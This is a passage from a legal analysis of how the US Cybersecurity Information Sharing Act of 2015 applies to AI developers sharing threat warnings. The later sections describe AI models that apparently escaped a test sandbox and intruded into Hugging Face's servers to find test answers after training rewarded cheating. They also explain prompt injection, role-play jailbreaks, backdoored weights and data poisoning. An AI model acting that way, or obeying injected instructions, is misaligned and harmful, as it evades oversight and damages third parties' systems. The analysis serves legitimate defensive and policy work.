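The section removes the Act's protection from all of these but does not itself make them illegal. Courts still apply ordinary antitrust law, under which some exchanges of cost information are lawful. A useful message can therefore lose protection because of one excluded item. A developer that sends a rival ten accounts that took part in an attack is sharing indicators, but if it sends its whole customer database so that the rival can look for matches, it is sharing a customer list, even if its reasons are good.

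Under section 1507(g), nothing in the Act supersedes an agreement between companies, including terms of service. Suppose a developer has promised a business customer never to disclose anything about the customer's account, and then sends a rival developer the account's details after an attacker takes it over. The developer could argue that section 1505 bars every lawsuit over sharing indicators. The customer would reply that "nothing" in the Act, including section 1505, supersedes the contract. The customer's argument seems stronger, so developers would do better to write an exception for security warnings into their contracts.

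### Agreements to act together

Rivals that have exchanged warnings may also want to agree to cut off the attacker. The exemption clearly covers exchanging warnings, but an agreement to refuse to serve a customer may count as a boycott.

The Act does not define "boycotting". In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), the Supreme Court said that courts had generally treated boycotts as automatically illegal only when powerful firms cut off suppliers or customers to discourage them from dealing with a competitor. Two companies that refuse service to someone who attacked both of them have a different aim, and might well win under the rule of reason. But section 1507(e) doesn't distinguish between harmful boycotts and defensible ones, so the companies might have to defend their refusal without the Act's protection. Their case would be weaker if the customer competed with them, because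 they would be denying a competitor a service it might need.

The boundary is difficult to draw because a blocking rule is itself a defensive measure. The exemption covers one company sending another a rule that blocks a particular account. If the two companies also promise each other to apply the rule, they could argue that the promise is "assistance" in preventing a threat. A plaintiff would say the promise adds no security beyond what the rule already provides, and only prevents the blocked customer from switching to the other company.

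The cautious approach is for each company to check the warning against its own records, decide for itself whether to block the account and write down its reasons. If both block the account on the same afternoon, someone may still accuse them of agreeing to do so. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), parallel conduct alone is not enough to support an antitrust complaint, but a plaintiff could cite the warning as further evidence of an agreement. Notes showing that the companies decided separately would help them answer that claim.

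### An attempted intrusion at two developers

Suppose two AI developers, Alder and Birch, compete for the same customers. An Alder employee opens a fraudulent job application, and the attached file installs malware on his laptop. Alder's security software detects the laptop trying to connect to three unfamiliar internet addresses and disconnects it before the intruders reach anything valuable. Section 1503 permits Alder to monitor and defend its own network in this way.

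Alder suspects the same people are targeting Birch. It prepares a warning with the three addresses, a signature for recognising the malware, and the subject line and sender of the email. All of these are indicators or defensive measures, and Alder's purpose is to protect Birch's systems. An engineer reviews the warning and deletes the employee's name, which Birch does not need. She sends it over an encrypted channel and marks it for Birch's security team only.

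Birch can now search its network for the malware and block the three addresses. To forward the warning to the company that hosts its servers, it must first ask Alder, because Alder restricted the warning to Birch's own team.

One of the addresses belongs to a small web-hosting firm whose machine the attackers had hijacked. The firm loses business when Birch blocks the address, and sues Alder for negligence and defamation. Alder can ask the court to dismiss the case promptly under section 1505, because the suit is about sharing an indicator. The same section protects Birch for receiving the warning but not for blocking the address, so Birch must defend the blocking with its permission under section 1503 and ordinary defences. If the hosting firm also claims that the two developers violated antitrust law by exchanging the warning, they can rely on the Act's antitrust exemption.

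Birch then finds the malware on 40 of its own machines and asks for help. Alder lends it two engineers for a week, and Birch later returns the favour. The antitrust exemption covers these loans because they are assistance in investigating and mitigating a threat. Birch must consent in writing before Alder's engineers monitor its systems or install defences there. Section 1505 then protects the monitoring, but it does not protect Alder against a claim for damage if an engineer accidentally wipes one of Birch's databases while removing malware. The two companies should therefore agree beforehand on who pays for mistakes.

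The loan also creates a risk that engineers repairing Birch's network will see information that no written warning would contain, such as its customer contracts or the release date of its next model. The exemption does not cover the exchange of such information, even by accident. Alder should send engineers who have no role in product decisions, and Birch should limit their access to the affected machines. The companies should also be careful about promising not to hire each other's engineers. A narrow promise that lasts only as long as the loan may be defensible as a necessary part of the arrangement, but a general one could amount to dividing up the market for skilled staff.

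Finally, somebody suggests that both companies stop serving every customer of the hosting firm until it improves its security. The lawyers should stop the conversation here. Each company can decide for itself which traffic is too dangerous to accept, but an agreement to refuse a whole group of customers could be a boycott, which the exemption would not cover.

### Repeated expiry and renewal

Congress originally passed the 2015 Act for ten years and has since renewed it only for short periods. In September 2025 the House passed a temporary funding bill that would have extended the Act to 21 November, but it failed in the Senate. The Act lapsed on 30 September 2025, at the start of a long government shutdown.

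On 12 November 2025 Congress revived the Act until 30 January 2026. DWT's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) recounts that it then lapsed again for several days during a partial shutdown, before a spending law signed on 3 February extended it to 30 September. In September Congress extended it again, to 11 December. Defense One's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026) reports that this extension was part of a package to keep the government open beyond the midterm elections.

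The 2015 Act expires on Friday 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it. On 8 December, members of the House introduced another temporary funding bill, the *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would move the government's main funding deadline to 19 March 2027. Matishak (2026) reports in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve under House spending bill* that the bill would also extend the Act.

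These extensions have changed the Act's dates but not its substance. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026* (2025) notes that Congress had several bills to amend the Act but chose in November 2025 to leave the existing law intact.

### What a lapse removes

For anything they do after the Act lapses, companies lose the bar on lawsuits, the antitrust exemption and the permission to share information despite other laws. They also lose the special protections for information they give the government.

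Section 1510(b) keeps the Act in effect for actions companies took and information they obtained before the lapse. If Alder warned Birch in August 2025, Alder could still rely on the Act in a lawsuit filed that October. The Act's conditions also still apply, so Birch would have to respect Alder's restrictions on the warning.

The law is less clear if Birch receives a warning before a lapse and forwards it afterwards. Birch could argue that the Act still governs information obtained earlier, including the permission to share it further. A plaintiff could reply that forwarding the warning was a new action, taken when no permission existed. Section 1510(b) mentions both actions and information, which gives Birch a reasonable argument, but a cautious lawyer would not want to rely on it.

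Congress can close a gap in protection retroactively. The February 2026 renewal applied from 30 September 2025, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) by the law firm Wiley Rein, so companies that kept sharing through the autumn of 2025 appear to have regained their protection. But a lawyer giving advice in October 2025 could not have known whether Congress would renew the Act or make the renewal retroactive.

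Sharing does not become illegal during a lapse. Companies can still argue that exchanging technical warnings does not harm competition, as the enforcement agencies said in 2014. DWT notes that most general state privacy laws also allow companies to use and disclose personal data to prevent or respond to security incidents. California's exception for fighting fraud and other illegal activity is narrower and covers only disclosures to law enforcement.

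The federal Stored Communications Act restricts the disclosure of customers' messages but has an exception for protecting the provider's own rights or property. That exception suits a company investigating an attack on itself, but fits less well when the company sends messages to a rival to help the rival protect its property. DWT advised companies to suspend any sharing that might break another law unless an exception applied, and to remove or disguise personal data wherever possible.

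During the first lapse, Cybersecurity Dive (2025) reported that federal officials, executives and security experts were alarmed that the government might be receiving less information. The Congressional Research Service warns that, without the Act's explicit authorisations, the market for security services may collapse. That seems unlikely, because companies bought security services before 2015 and can still consent to having a contractor monitor their systems. Delay seems more likely, as lawyers review messages that engineers would otherwise have sent at once.

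### Why Congress has not agreed on a longer renewal

The Act has broad support. In September 2025 Representative Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Committee on Homeland Security, introduced a bill to renew it until 2035, and his committee approved it unanimously the next day. The bill would also have let companies use AI to remove personal information from warnings, and extended some of the Act's protections to the use of AI for security. The Trump administration has repeatedly asked for a multi-year renewal. In November 2026 banks, utilities and other industries urged Congress to use the annual defence bill to extend the protections through 2035, as DiMolfetta reports.

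The main obstacle to renewal has been Senator Rand Paul, the Republican chairman of the Senate committee responsible for homeland security. DWT reports that he blocked it because he wanted limits on the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which runs the federal government's threat-sharing programme. He and other Republicans accuse the agency of suppressing conservative speech in its work against disinformation. Garbarino's bill did not include the limits Paul wanted.

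Letting the Act lapse puts little direct pressure on the agency, whose core powers come from a different statute. But because so many companies want the Act renewed, a senator who wants to restrict the agency can use renewal to bargain. Paul's chairmanship is ending, and Matishak reports that Senator Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, is expected to lead the committee next year, which may make a long renewal easier.

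### The privacy objections

Privacy was the larger dispute in 2015. Critics objected to the broad definitions and worried about what the government would do with the information. The Department of Homeland Security must pass indicators from its automated channel to other federal agencies, including the Department of Defense, in real time. Besides network security, the permitted uses include responding to specific threats of death or serious economic harm, protecting children, and prosecuting identity fraud, espionage and the theft of trade secrets. Personal information that a company volunteers in a security warning can therefore reach criminal investigators without a warrant.

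Congress addressed some of these concerns in the Act. It prohibited the government from using shared information for purposes outside the permitted list, and it barred the Department of Defense, including the National Security Agency, from running an additional channel for receiving indicators. Agencies must follow guidelines on deleting unrelated personal information and on how long they keep indicators. They cannot force a company to provide indicators or make a grant or contract conditional on sharing them.

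An industry coalition that supports the Act also argues that companies and the government have safeguarded privacy well under it. As evidence, its letter to Congress, NTCA's *Reauthorizing CISA 2015 Letter* (2025), quotes the Congressional Research Service's statement that recent reviews by inspectors general had not found personal information shared in violation of the Act.

This is reassuring about compliance but only partly answers the critics. Companies have to remove only personal information that they know is unrelated to a threat, so they may share a good deal of it without violating the Act. Inspectors general also audit federal agencies, so their reviews are weak evidence about what companies send each other. For the exchange between Alder and Birch, the main safeguards are Alder's review of the warning and the restrictions Alder places on Birch.

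### The White House memorandum of December 2026

On 7 December 2026, with the Act due to expire that Friday, the White House told federal agencies in a memorandum to "immediately review their existing policies and authorities" on vulnerabilities, incidents and reporting. Agencies should then take whatever lawful steps are necessary to encourage companies to share information voluntarily with the government and with each other (Geller, 2026, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*).

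Agencies have 12 months for this work. Stan (2026), in *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat sharing*, reports that they should propose ways to reduce the liability companies can face for reporting incidents, including those they have no legal duty to disclose. Companies would remain responsible for fixing the flaws they report. Shahid (2026), in *White House sends urgent message to private sector over cyber threat information sharing*, describes the memorandum as a temporary fix in case Congress does not renew the Act.

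The memorandum could reduce some risks. A regulator with discretion over penalties could promise not to fine a company for a weakness the company reported voluntarily. The Justice Department could publish new guidance on sharing between competitors, or answer requests for business review letters more quickly.

But a president cannot use a memorandum to create an antitrust exemption, order courts to dismiss private lawsuits, override state privacy laws, or stop state attorneys general from enforcing their states' antitrust laws. If the Act lapsed and Alder warned Birch the next day, the hosting firm could sue both companies, and the memorandum would give neither a defence.

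## How attacks on and by AI models fit the definitions

The 2015 Act's definitions do not mention AI, so lawyers have to apply words about network attacks to attacks on models. A warning can qualify if it describes any of the following: a cybersecurity threat, a security vulnerability or a method of defeating a security control. The servers that run a model are clearly an information system, and the weights are information stored on it. Most of the uncertainty comes from the words "unauthorized", "integrity" and "security control".

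Specialists disagree about whether the Act's definitions cover AI risks. Just Security says the Act focuses on traditional cybersecurity and does not cover the current risks from AI. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose member companies share threat intelligence. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he says he could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI needs, though he also wants Congress to update them. The Act's text supports Daniel's view for most attacks, and Just Security's view for dangers that involve no attack on a computer.

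### Theft of model weights

Someone who steals model weights by intrusion works like any other data thief. They might obtain an employee's password, move between machines until they reach the storage that holds the weights, and copy the files to a server they control. This is a cybersecurity threat because the developer did not authorise the copying and it harms the confidentiality of the files, even though the originals stay where they were.

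Theft by an employee is slightly harder to classify. Suppose an engineer at Alder, whose job gives her access to the weights, copies them to a personal account the week before she joins a competitor. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer with a valid login did not violate the federal hacking statute by searching a database for an improper reason. The engineer could argue that she was authorised too. But liability under the hacking statute depends on whether a person's access was authorised, while the 2015 Act's definition depends on whether the effort to harm confidentiality was authorised. Alder allowed her to work on the weights but not to take them. The Act's exclusion for breaking consumer terms does not apply, because an employment contract is not a consumer agreement.

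Alder can tell Birch how the thief got in and which addresses received the files. It can also send a fingerprint of the stolen files, which would let Birch recognise a copy. One category of indicator expressly includes a description of the information an attacker took, but the description should be short. A rival could work out roughly how large the model is from the exact size of the files alone, and Birch doesn't need that figure to search its own network for unusually large transfers. Test scores and a launch date would not be necessary.

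### Backdoored components and poisoned data

AI developers build on software, datasets and models that other people publish, and an attacker can tamper with any of them. The simplest method is to put malicious code in a download. Blockport's *Malicious loader code in Hugging Face repo posed as OpenAI* describes a collection of files that impersonated an OpenAI release on Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets. During set-up, a program in the collection contacted the attackers' servers for more code. HiddenLayer, the security firm that found it, identified six other collections with almost identical programs. The attackers had put the code in files that accompanied the model, not in its weights, so this was ordinary malware, and the server addresses and the program's signature are ordinary indicators.

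An attacker can also hide a backdoor in the weights themselves, for example by training an open model to write sound code until a certain phrase appears in a request, and code with a hidden flaw after that. A security vulnerability must be an attribute of "hardware, software, process, or procedure". The better view is that weights are software for this purpose, because they determine what the program does, though a plaintiff could argue that they are only data. A developer that warned others about the model could also argue that publishing it was a threat whether or not weights are software, because the publisher acted through an information system in a way that may harm other people's systems.

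Poisoning training data fits the definitions less clearly, because the attacker may not break into any system. They can publish pages on their own website and wait for developers' crawlers, which collect text from the web, to pick them up. If enough pages associate a rare phrase with a certain behaviour, a model trained on them may learn the association.

The attacker would say that he needed no permission to write on his own website, that the developer chose to copy his pages, and that the First Amendment protects what he wrote. The developer would reply that being allowed to publish text does not give him permission to tamper with a model. Similarly, someone who leaves infected memory sticks in a company's car park has no permission to infect its computers, even though he owns the sticks and employees choose to pick them up. The developer's argument seems stronger when the attacker hid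 the text from human readers and wrote it to control the model.

The case for treating data poisoning as an attack is weaker when artists do it to protect their work. In 2024 researchers at the University of Chicago released Nightshade, a tool that alters images in ways people barely notice, so that models trained on them learn false associations. An illustrator who uses it on her portfolio intends to damage any model that copies her work, and no developer has authorised her to do so. But she is protecting her own pictures on her own site, and a court might well decide that she needs no authorisation for that. A developer that circulated her name as an attacker's would take a real legal risk.

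In a clear case of poisoning, a developer could share the addresses of the pages, fingerprints of the documents, the trigger phrase and the trick that got the text past its data filters. It should not send its full list of training sources so that a rival can compare it with its own. The rival does not need the list to find the poisoned pages, and would learn a good deal from it about how the sender builds its models.

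### Prompt injection

An AI agent is a model that can take actions, such as reading email or running programs. It receives its user's instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell the two apart. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by hiding instructions in the material. For example, an attacker might send the user an email containing an invisible instruction to forward recent contracts to an outside address. When the user asks the agent to summarize her inbox, it may forward the contracts.

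That is a threat, because the attacker used an information system to try to obtain confidential files without permission. It is less clear which category of indicator applies. The closest one, which Congress wrote with phishing in mind, covers methods of causing "a user with legitimate access" to unwittingly let an attacker in. The agent has legitimate access, but "user" probably means a person. A lawyer can avoid this problem by pointing to the human user, who unwittingly set off the attack when she asked for the summary. The category for methods of exploiting a vulnerability also fits, and it does not require a user.

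Some hidden instructions do much less harm. Suppose a job applicant adds a line to his CV in white text on a white background, telling any AI system to rate him as outstanding, and the employer's screening software does so. The employer could say that the applicant compromised the integrity of its records. The applicant could answer that he sent his CV through the proper form, and that applicants have long filled CVs with keywords to get better results from screening software.

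A definition of "threat" that covers any false information in an employer's records would cover every lie on a CV. A narrower test would cover applicants who change how the system works, but not those who only give it wrong facts. Hidden instructions in a CV could still count under that test, because they replace the employer's instructions with the applicant's. A company that wants legal protection would do better to share the technique without the applicant's name.

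In the email case, the company can share the hidden text, the method of hiding it, the sender's address and the address that was to receive the contracts. It should not share the user's whole conversation with the agent, which may contain her correspondence and is not needed to explain the attack.

### Jailbreaks

Suppose a customer with a valid account asks a model how to make a nerve agent, and the model refuses. He then asks for a story in which a chemist explains the process to a student, and the model writes it. He has not stolen a password or entered any part of the system that was closed to him.

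Some jailbreaks resemble ordinary attacks. A user may trick a company's chatbot into revealing another customer's details, or trick an agent into deleting files, and either would harm confidentiality or integrity in the usual sense. The nerve agent story is harder to classify because the user obtains text that the developer forbids but that isn't anyone's confidential information.

Jailbreaks seem to fit poorly under integrity, which usually means protection against improper modification. A jailbreak normally modifies nothing, including the model's weights. A classification of attacks on machine learning, published in March 2025 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body that sets technical standards, also suggests a poor fit. It treats getting round an owner's restrictions on use as a separate aim from breaching availability, integrity or privacy. The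 developer could still argue that the user harmed the system's integrity by making it do what its owner had tried to prevent.

The word "security" gives the developer a better argument. Congress listed it alongside availability, confidentiality and integrity without defining it, and courts try to give every word some effect. A developer could say that defeating a system's safeguards harms its security even if nothing in the system changes. A plaintiff would reply that "security" in this statute is about protecting computers, not what people do with the model's answers.

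#### Whether refusal training is a security control

A developer may not need to show a threat, because information that describes "a method of defeating a security control" is itself an indicator. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests by giving them many examples and rewarding refusals. Whether this training is a security control depends on what it protects, because the U.S. Code's *§ 650. Definitions* limits the term to controls "used to protect against an unauthorized effort" to harm the confidentiality, integrity and availability of an information system or its information.

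Some of a model's refusals can be security controls while others are not. Training a model not to write ransomware protects information systems, and Congress did not require that those systems belong to the developer. Training it not to explain nerve agents protects people's lives and has little to do with information systems. Security controls include management controls, such as staff rules, which also work indirectly. A developer could point to these if a plaintiff argued that refusing to write ransomware is too remote from any attack.

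This matters because one jailbreak often works on many subjects. If the story about a chemist also works when the character is a hacker explaining ransomware, the developer can describe the technique as a method of defeating a security control, but probably not if it works only for chemistry. Under the text, legal protection therefore seems to depend on whether an engineer tried the technique on a second subject, which is an odd result.

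Many developers also use classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers. The same test applies to classifiers as to trained refusals, even though classifiers look more like conventional security tools. A classifier probably qualifies if it blocks requests for malware, but probably not if it blocks only questions about viruses that infect people.

#### Consumer terms and honest testers

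A customer with a consumer account could argue that his jailbreak only broke the terms of service and so is not a threat. The developer would answer that he also got past a technical barrier. It is debatable whether a refusal is a barrier in the way a password is, since the customer used prompts to get an answer and disabled nothing. The exclusion for terms-of-service violations does not apply to methods of defeating a security control, so a developer would do better to describe the technique and say less about the customer.

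A broad reading of "unauthorized" creates problems for people who test models honestly. In 2024, 23 AI experts called for legal protection for researchers who look for flaws in good faith. Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar report in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* that the experts complained of uncertainty about how laws such as the federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), applied to systems like ChatGPT. The 2015 Act does not punish anyone, but developers that call every jailbreak "unauthorized" when they share warnings could find it harder to reassure researchers later.

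#### What a developer can share about a jailbreak

If a jailbreak gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent, the developer can share the jailbreak's wording or pattern and a rule for blocking it, provided that it wants to protect information systems. Stopping people from making nerve agents is not in itself a cybersecurity purpose. The antitrust exemption also requires that the sharing help with a cybersecurity threat, so the message should explain how the technique could assist hackers, if it could. The developer should leave out the model's answer, because recipients don't need it to recognise the jailbreak.

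### Hackers who use a model

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to try to break into about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people intervening only for a handful of important decisions. The hackers had told the model that they worked for a security company and were testing defences.

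The definitions easily cover this case, because people tried to enter other organisations' systems without authorisation, and the tool they used makes no difference. Unusually, the first company to notice was not one of the victims. A victim sees strange traffic on its own network, while the model's developer may see the attackers' instructions. The developer can share what it sees even though it is not the target.

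Anthropic could therefore have told a rival developer which accounts and network addresses the group used, and what false story it told the model. The false story was a jailbreak, but the doubts about jailbreaks do not apply because the hackers used it to carry out intrusions. A warning to a targeted organisation could also include the passwords the group had stolen from it. The rival would not need those passwords, so the developer should delete them from the rival's copy of the warning.

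A customer who has only asked questions is harder to judge. Someone who asks for code that breaks into a certain type of router may be a criminal, a student or the manufacturer's own security engineer. Even with the Act's low threshold for a threat, the request alone is weak evidence of what the customer will do. If the customer adds a hospital's network address and asks how to avoid leaving traces, the developer has a much stronger case for sharing the account's details.

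### A model that intrudes without instructions

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws, with their usual safeguards reduced for the test. The models got out of an isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the episode as evidence that AI agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed".

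That summer, Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access to three organisations' production systems during security tests (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, *AI Gone Rogue*, 2026). Meta has reported a similar intrusion by its own models, according to Axios.

#### Crimes need a guilty person

Lawyers first asked whether anyone had committed a crime. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* concludes that the CFAA would ordinarily prohibit a human from carrying out such an intrusion, but is difficult to apply here because no individual operator directed it. British law raises the same problem because, as HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) explains, the main offence requires a person who intends to gain access and knows that the access is unauthorised.

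The federal definition of an incident does not require intent. Access is "without lawful authority" if nobody entitled to permit it has done so. Hugging Face had not permitted the access, so it suffered an incident, whatever the models or their developers intended.

#### Whether an "effort" needs a human intention

Whether the definition of a threat applies is less certain, because it requires an "unauthorized effort". In ordinary English, making an effort means trying to do something. A plaintiff could argue that software does not try to do anything, and that OpenAI's staff were trying to keep the models contained. The plaintiff could add that a computer worm, which copies itself from machine to machine without further instructions, is different because it carries out its author's plan.

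There are good arguments that the definition does not require a human actor or malicious intent. It mentions neither a person nor a state of mind, although Congress included both in the hacking statute. Congress also defined "malicious cyber command and control", one category of indicator, as a method of unauthorised remote access or use, without requiring malice. The word "effort" also describes the models' conduct quite well. Alston & Bird (2026) points out that an agent can cause this kind of trouble without malicious intent, by using unauthorised methods to pursue its assigned goal.

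There is an even stronger practical argument for treating a model's unauthorised intrusion as a threat. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it knew that an AI agent had carried out the intrusion but not who was behind it. OpenAI announced five days later that its own models were responsible. If a threat required human intention, a company could not know whether the law protected its warning until investigators had found the source, and by then the warning might be useless. A court should probably hold that such an intrusion is a threat.

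The models also broke into some of OpenAI's own systems. This access was arguably unauthorised even though OpenAI owned both the models and the computers, because OpenAI had put controls in place to keep its models out. Similarly, an employee can break into their own company's payroll records. An attack on a mock network built for the test would be authorised, because the testers had agreed to it.

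#### What the two companies could share

Hugging Face used AI to extract indicators from a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards did not distinguish defenders from attackers and blocked the requests. It then ran an open-weight model on its own computers. Uploading attack data to another company's model also shares indicators with that company, so the uploader should first remove unrelated personal information, as the 2015 Act requires.

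The software flaws that OpenAI's models exploited are security vulnerabilities regardless of how the intrusion is classified. OpenAI reported a previously unknown flaw to the supplier of the affected software (OpenAI, 2026), a typical case of protected sharing. Other developers would probably have learned more from an account of why the models behaved as they did. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded the models for cheating, which may have made the intrusion more likely.

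It is doubtful whether that finding is an indicator. OpenAI could call it an "other attribute" of the threat, since it helps explain the models' conduct. A plaintiff would say that an attribute must help defenders recognise or stop the threat, as its timing or tools might. The plaintiff would also say that details of how a rival trains its models are commercially sensitive. OpenAI avoided the issue by publishing its explanation. A developer discussing the same problem privately with a competitor would have less certain protection.

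### Dangerous abilities that no one has used

Developers also test models for abilities that could cause great harm. Suppose Alder finds that its new model can guide a person with little training through the steps of growing a dangerous virus. Nobody has asked the model to do this outside the test. Alder thinks Birch's next model will probably have the same ability, and wants to warn Birch.

The warning does not fit the definitions. Alder's testers used an information system, but they had permission and did not harm it. No incident has occurred, because the finding does not jeopardise any computer or information. The ability is not a security vulnerability either, since it does not help anyone defeat a security control. Alder's purpose, preventing an epidemic, is not a cybersecurity purpose. Congress was worried about stolen data and disabled networks in 2015, so it had no reason to include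 any of this.

A finding about hacking ability comes closer to fitting the definitions. If the model discovers a flaw in a particular web browser, that flaw is a vulnerability and Alder can share it. The model's general skill at hacking is probably not a vulnerability, because a court would probably limit the term to weaknesses in the system under attack. Alder could argue that the skill is an attribute of software that "could enable or facilitate the defeat of a security control". Those words do literally cover it, but they would also cover every password-cracking program.

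Developers already treat these findings as part of security. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three kinds of information that its members agreed in March 2025 to exchange. The first two, vulnerabilities and threats, largely overlap with what the Act covers. The third, "capabilities of concern", includes abilities related to biological weapons and to models acting autonomously, and most of it falls outside the Act. Companies can still share these findings lawfully under ordinary antitrust law, though a result that reveals what an unreleased model can do is riskier to share.

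Congress has started to consider this gap. In June 2026, Representative Bob Latta proposed an amendment in the U.S. House that defined a covered risk to include AI's potential to "substantially facilitate" the development of biological and other weapons. The collaboration bill takes up the same idea.

### Proposals to add AI to the definitions

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Widespread Information Management for the Welfare of Infrastructure and Government Act* (2025), Representative Garbarino's renewal bill, would add AI to the definition of a cyber threat indicator. The category for security vulnerabilities would expressly cover those affecting technologies on a White House list, "such as artificial intelligence", including flaws in the software or hardware supply chain. This would help most with backdoored models, because a plaintiff could no longer easily argue that a flaw in a model's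 weights was not a flaw in software.

The bill would also add "compromise" wherever the definitions of an indicator and a vulnerability refer to the "defeat" of a security control. That might help bring jailbreaks within those definitions, because an input that gets past a model's refusals one time in fifty has arguably compromised them without defeating them. But the bill would leave the definitions of a threat, an incident and a security control unchanged, so it would not settle whether refusal training is a security control or whether a model can make an unauthorised effort.

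The next day, Garbarino offered a similar text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025) kept the new wording on AI. It also made staff at companies that own or operate AI eligible for one-time access to classified information, and added those companies to the ones the government should warn quickly about threats. Neither change would affect what developers can tell each other.

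Senator Gary Peters has sponsored two Senate bills to renew the Act, neither of which would add AI to its definitions. The first would extend the Act without changes, according to Roll Call. The second, *To reauthorize the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (U.S. Senate, 2025), would rename the Act and cover the period when it had lapsed.

Other proposals would define AI problems without extending the safe harbour. In June 2026 Representative Deborah Ross offered a revised text of a bill on reporting AI flaws, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026). It defines a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of a policy on an AI system's safety, security or other undesirable effects. The definition requires neither malicious intent nor harm, and a jailbreak that gets a model to help with nerve agents would clearly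 meet it. The bill would have NIST develop a database for voluntary reports and work with industry and others to define AI security and safety incidents. But it does not protect companies from lawsuits, so a developer that reported a flaw could be sued over the report.

Definitions that mention AI can also leave gaps. The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), which did not become law, listed data poisoning and "abuse attacks" as ways of exploiting a weakness in an AI system. But it defined an AI security incident as an event that makes it easier for a "third party" to extract information about a system or manipulate it. This definition would not have covered the best-known AI security incident of 2026, because no third party manipulated the models that entered Hugging Face.

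Supporters of an update disagree mainly about when to make it. CNAS's *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026) argues that repeated lapses and short extensions undermine the certainty that companies and the government need to modernise sharing for AI. Daniel proposes renewing the Act unchanged for a few years, which would give Congress time to write new definitions. Renewing it first seems sensible, since new wording on AI would be of little use if the protections attached to it expired. Congress should also describe any new wording as a clarification. Otherwise, plaintiffs could cite the change as evidence that the old definitions excluded AI attacks, and use it against companies that had already shared warnings.

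### Cases and probable results

An asterisk marks a result based only on interpretation of the statutory text. The other results follow from official examples of ordinary network attacks, except those for biological findings, which agree with Just Security's view of the Act.

| Case | Main doubt | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder steals weights | None | Threat |
| Employee takes weights* | Whether her valid access made the effort authorised | Threat |
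| Malicious code in a downloaded component | None | Threat |
| Backdoor hidden in weights* | Whether weights are software | Vulnerability, and probably a threat |
| Poisoned pages on the attacker's own website* | Whether publishing them is an unauthorised effort | Probably a threat if he hid the text and meant to control the model |
| Prompt injection that steals files* | Which category of indicator applies | Threat |
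| Jailbreak that also works for hacking requests* | Whether refusal training is a security control | Probably an indicator, even if there is no threat |
| Jailbreak that works only for other forbidden text* | Whether it harms a system's security or integrity | Probably not covered |
| People hack with a model's help | None | Threat |
| Model intrudes without instructions* | Whether an effort needs a human intention | Incident, and probably a threat |
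| Test shows a model could help make a biological weapon | None, because no computer is at risk | Not covered |

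## Whether copying a model through its public interface is a cybersecurity threat

Someone can distil a model without a break-in by asking it questions through its public interface and keeping the answers, which they have often paid for. Whether the 2015 Act protects a warning about such copying therefore depends on how the copier got access and what they took. The campaigns that American developers disclosed in 2026 differ on both points.

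### The disclosures of February 2026

The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026. Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of generating over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | What it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Step-by-step reasoning, grading of other answers, and censorship-safe replies to political questions |
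| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, use of software tools and computer vision, and later Claude's own reasoning |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of software tools |

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. Anthropic says the laboratories bought access from proxy services, which resell it through large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

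A single request from such a campaign can look harmless. In Anthropic's example, the user tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. Anthropic recognised the copying because variations of that request arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

Google and OpenAI had made their own disclosures on 12 February. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Google's Gemini model reveal its full reasoning, which Google normally shows only in summary. It attributed such attempts to companies and researchers around the world. The Taipei Times (2026) reported that OpenAI wrote to a House committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories' work. According to Just Security, OpenAI also said that DeepSeek employees had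 developed ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

Outsiders cannot check most of these claims. Anthropic said it identified the laboratories with high confidence, partly from network addresses and partly because data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, but it has not published that data. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI offered no hard evidence when it linked part of a later campaign to people associated with Moonshot.

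### What the copying laboratories gained

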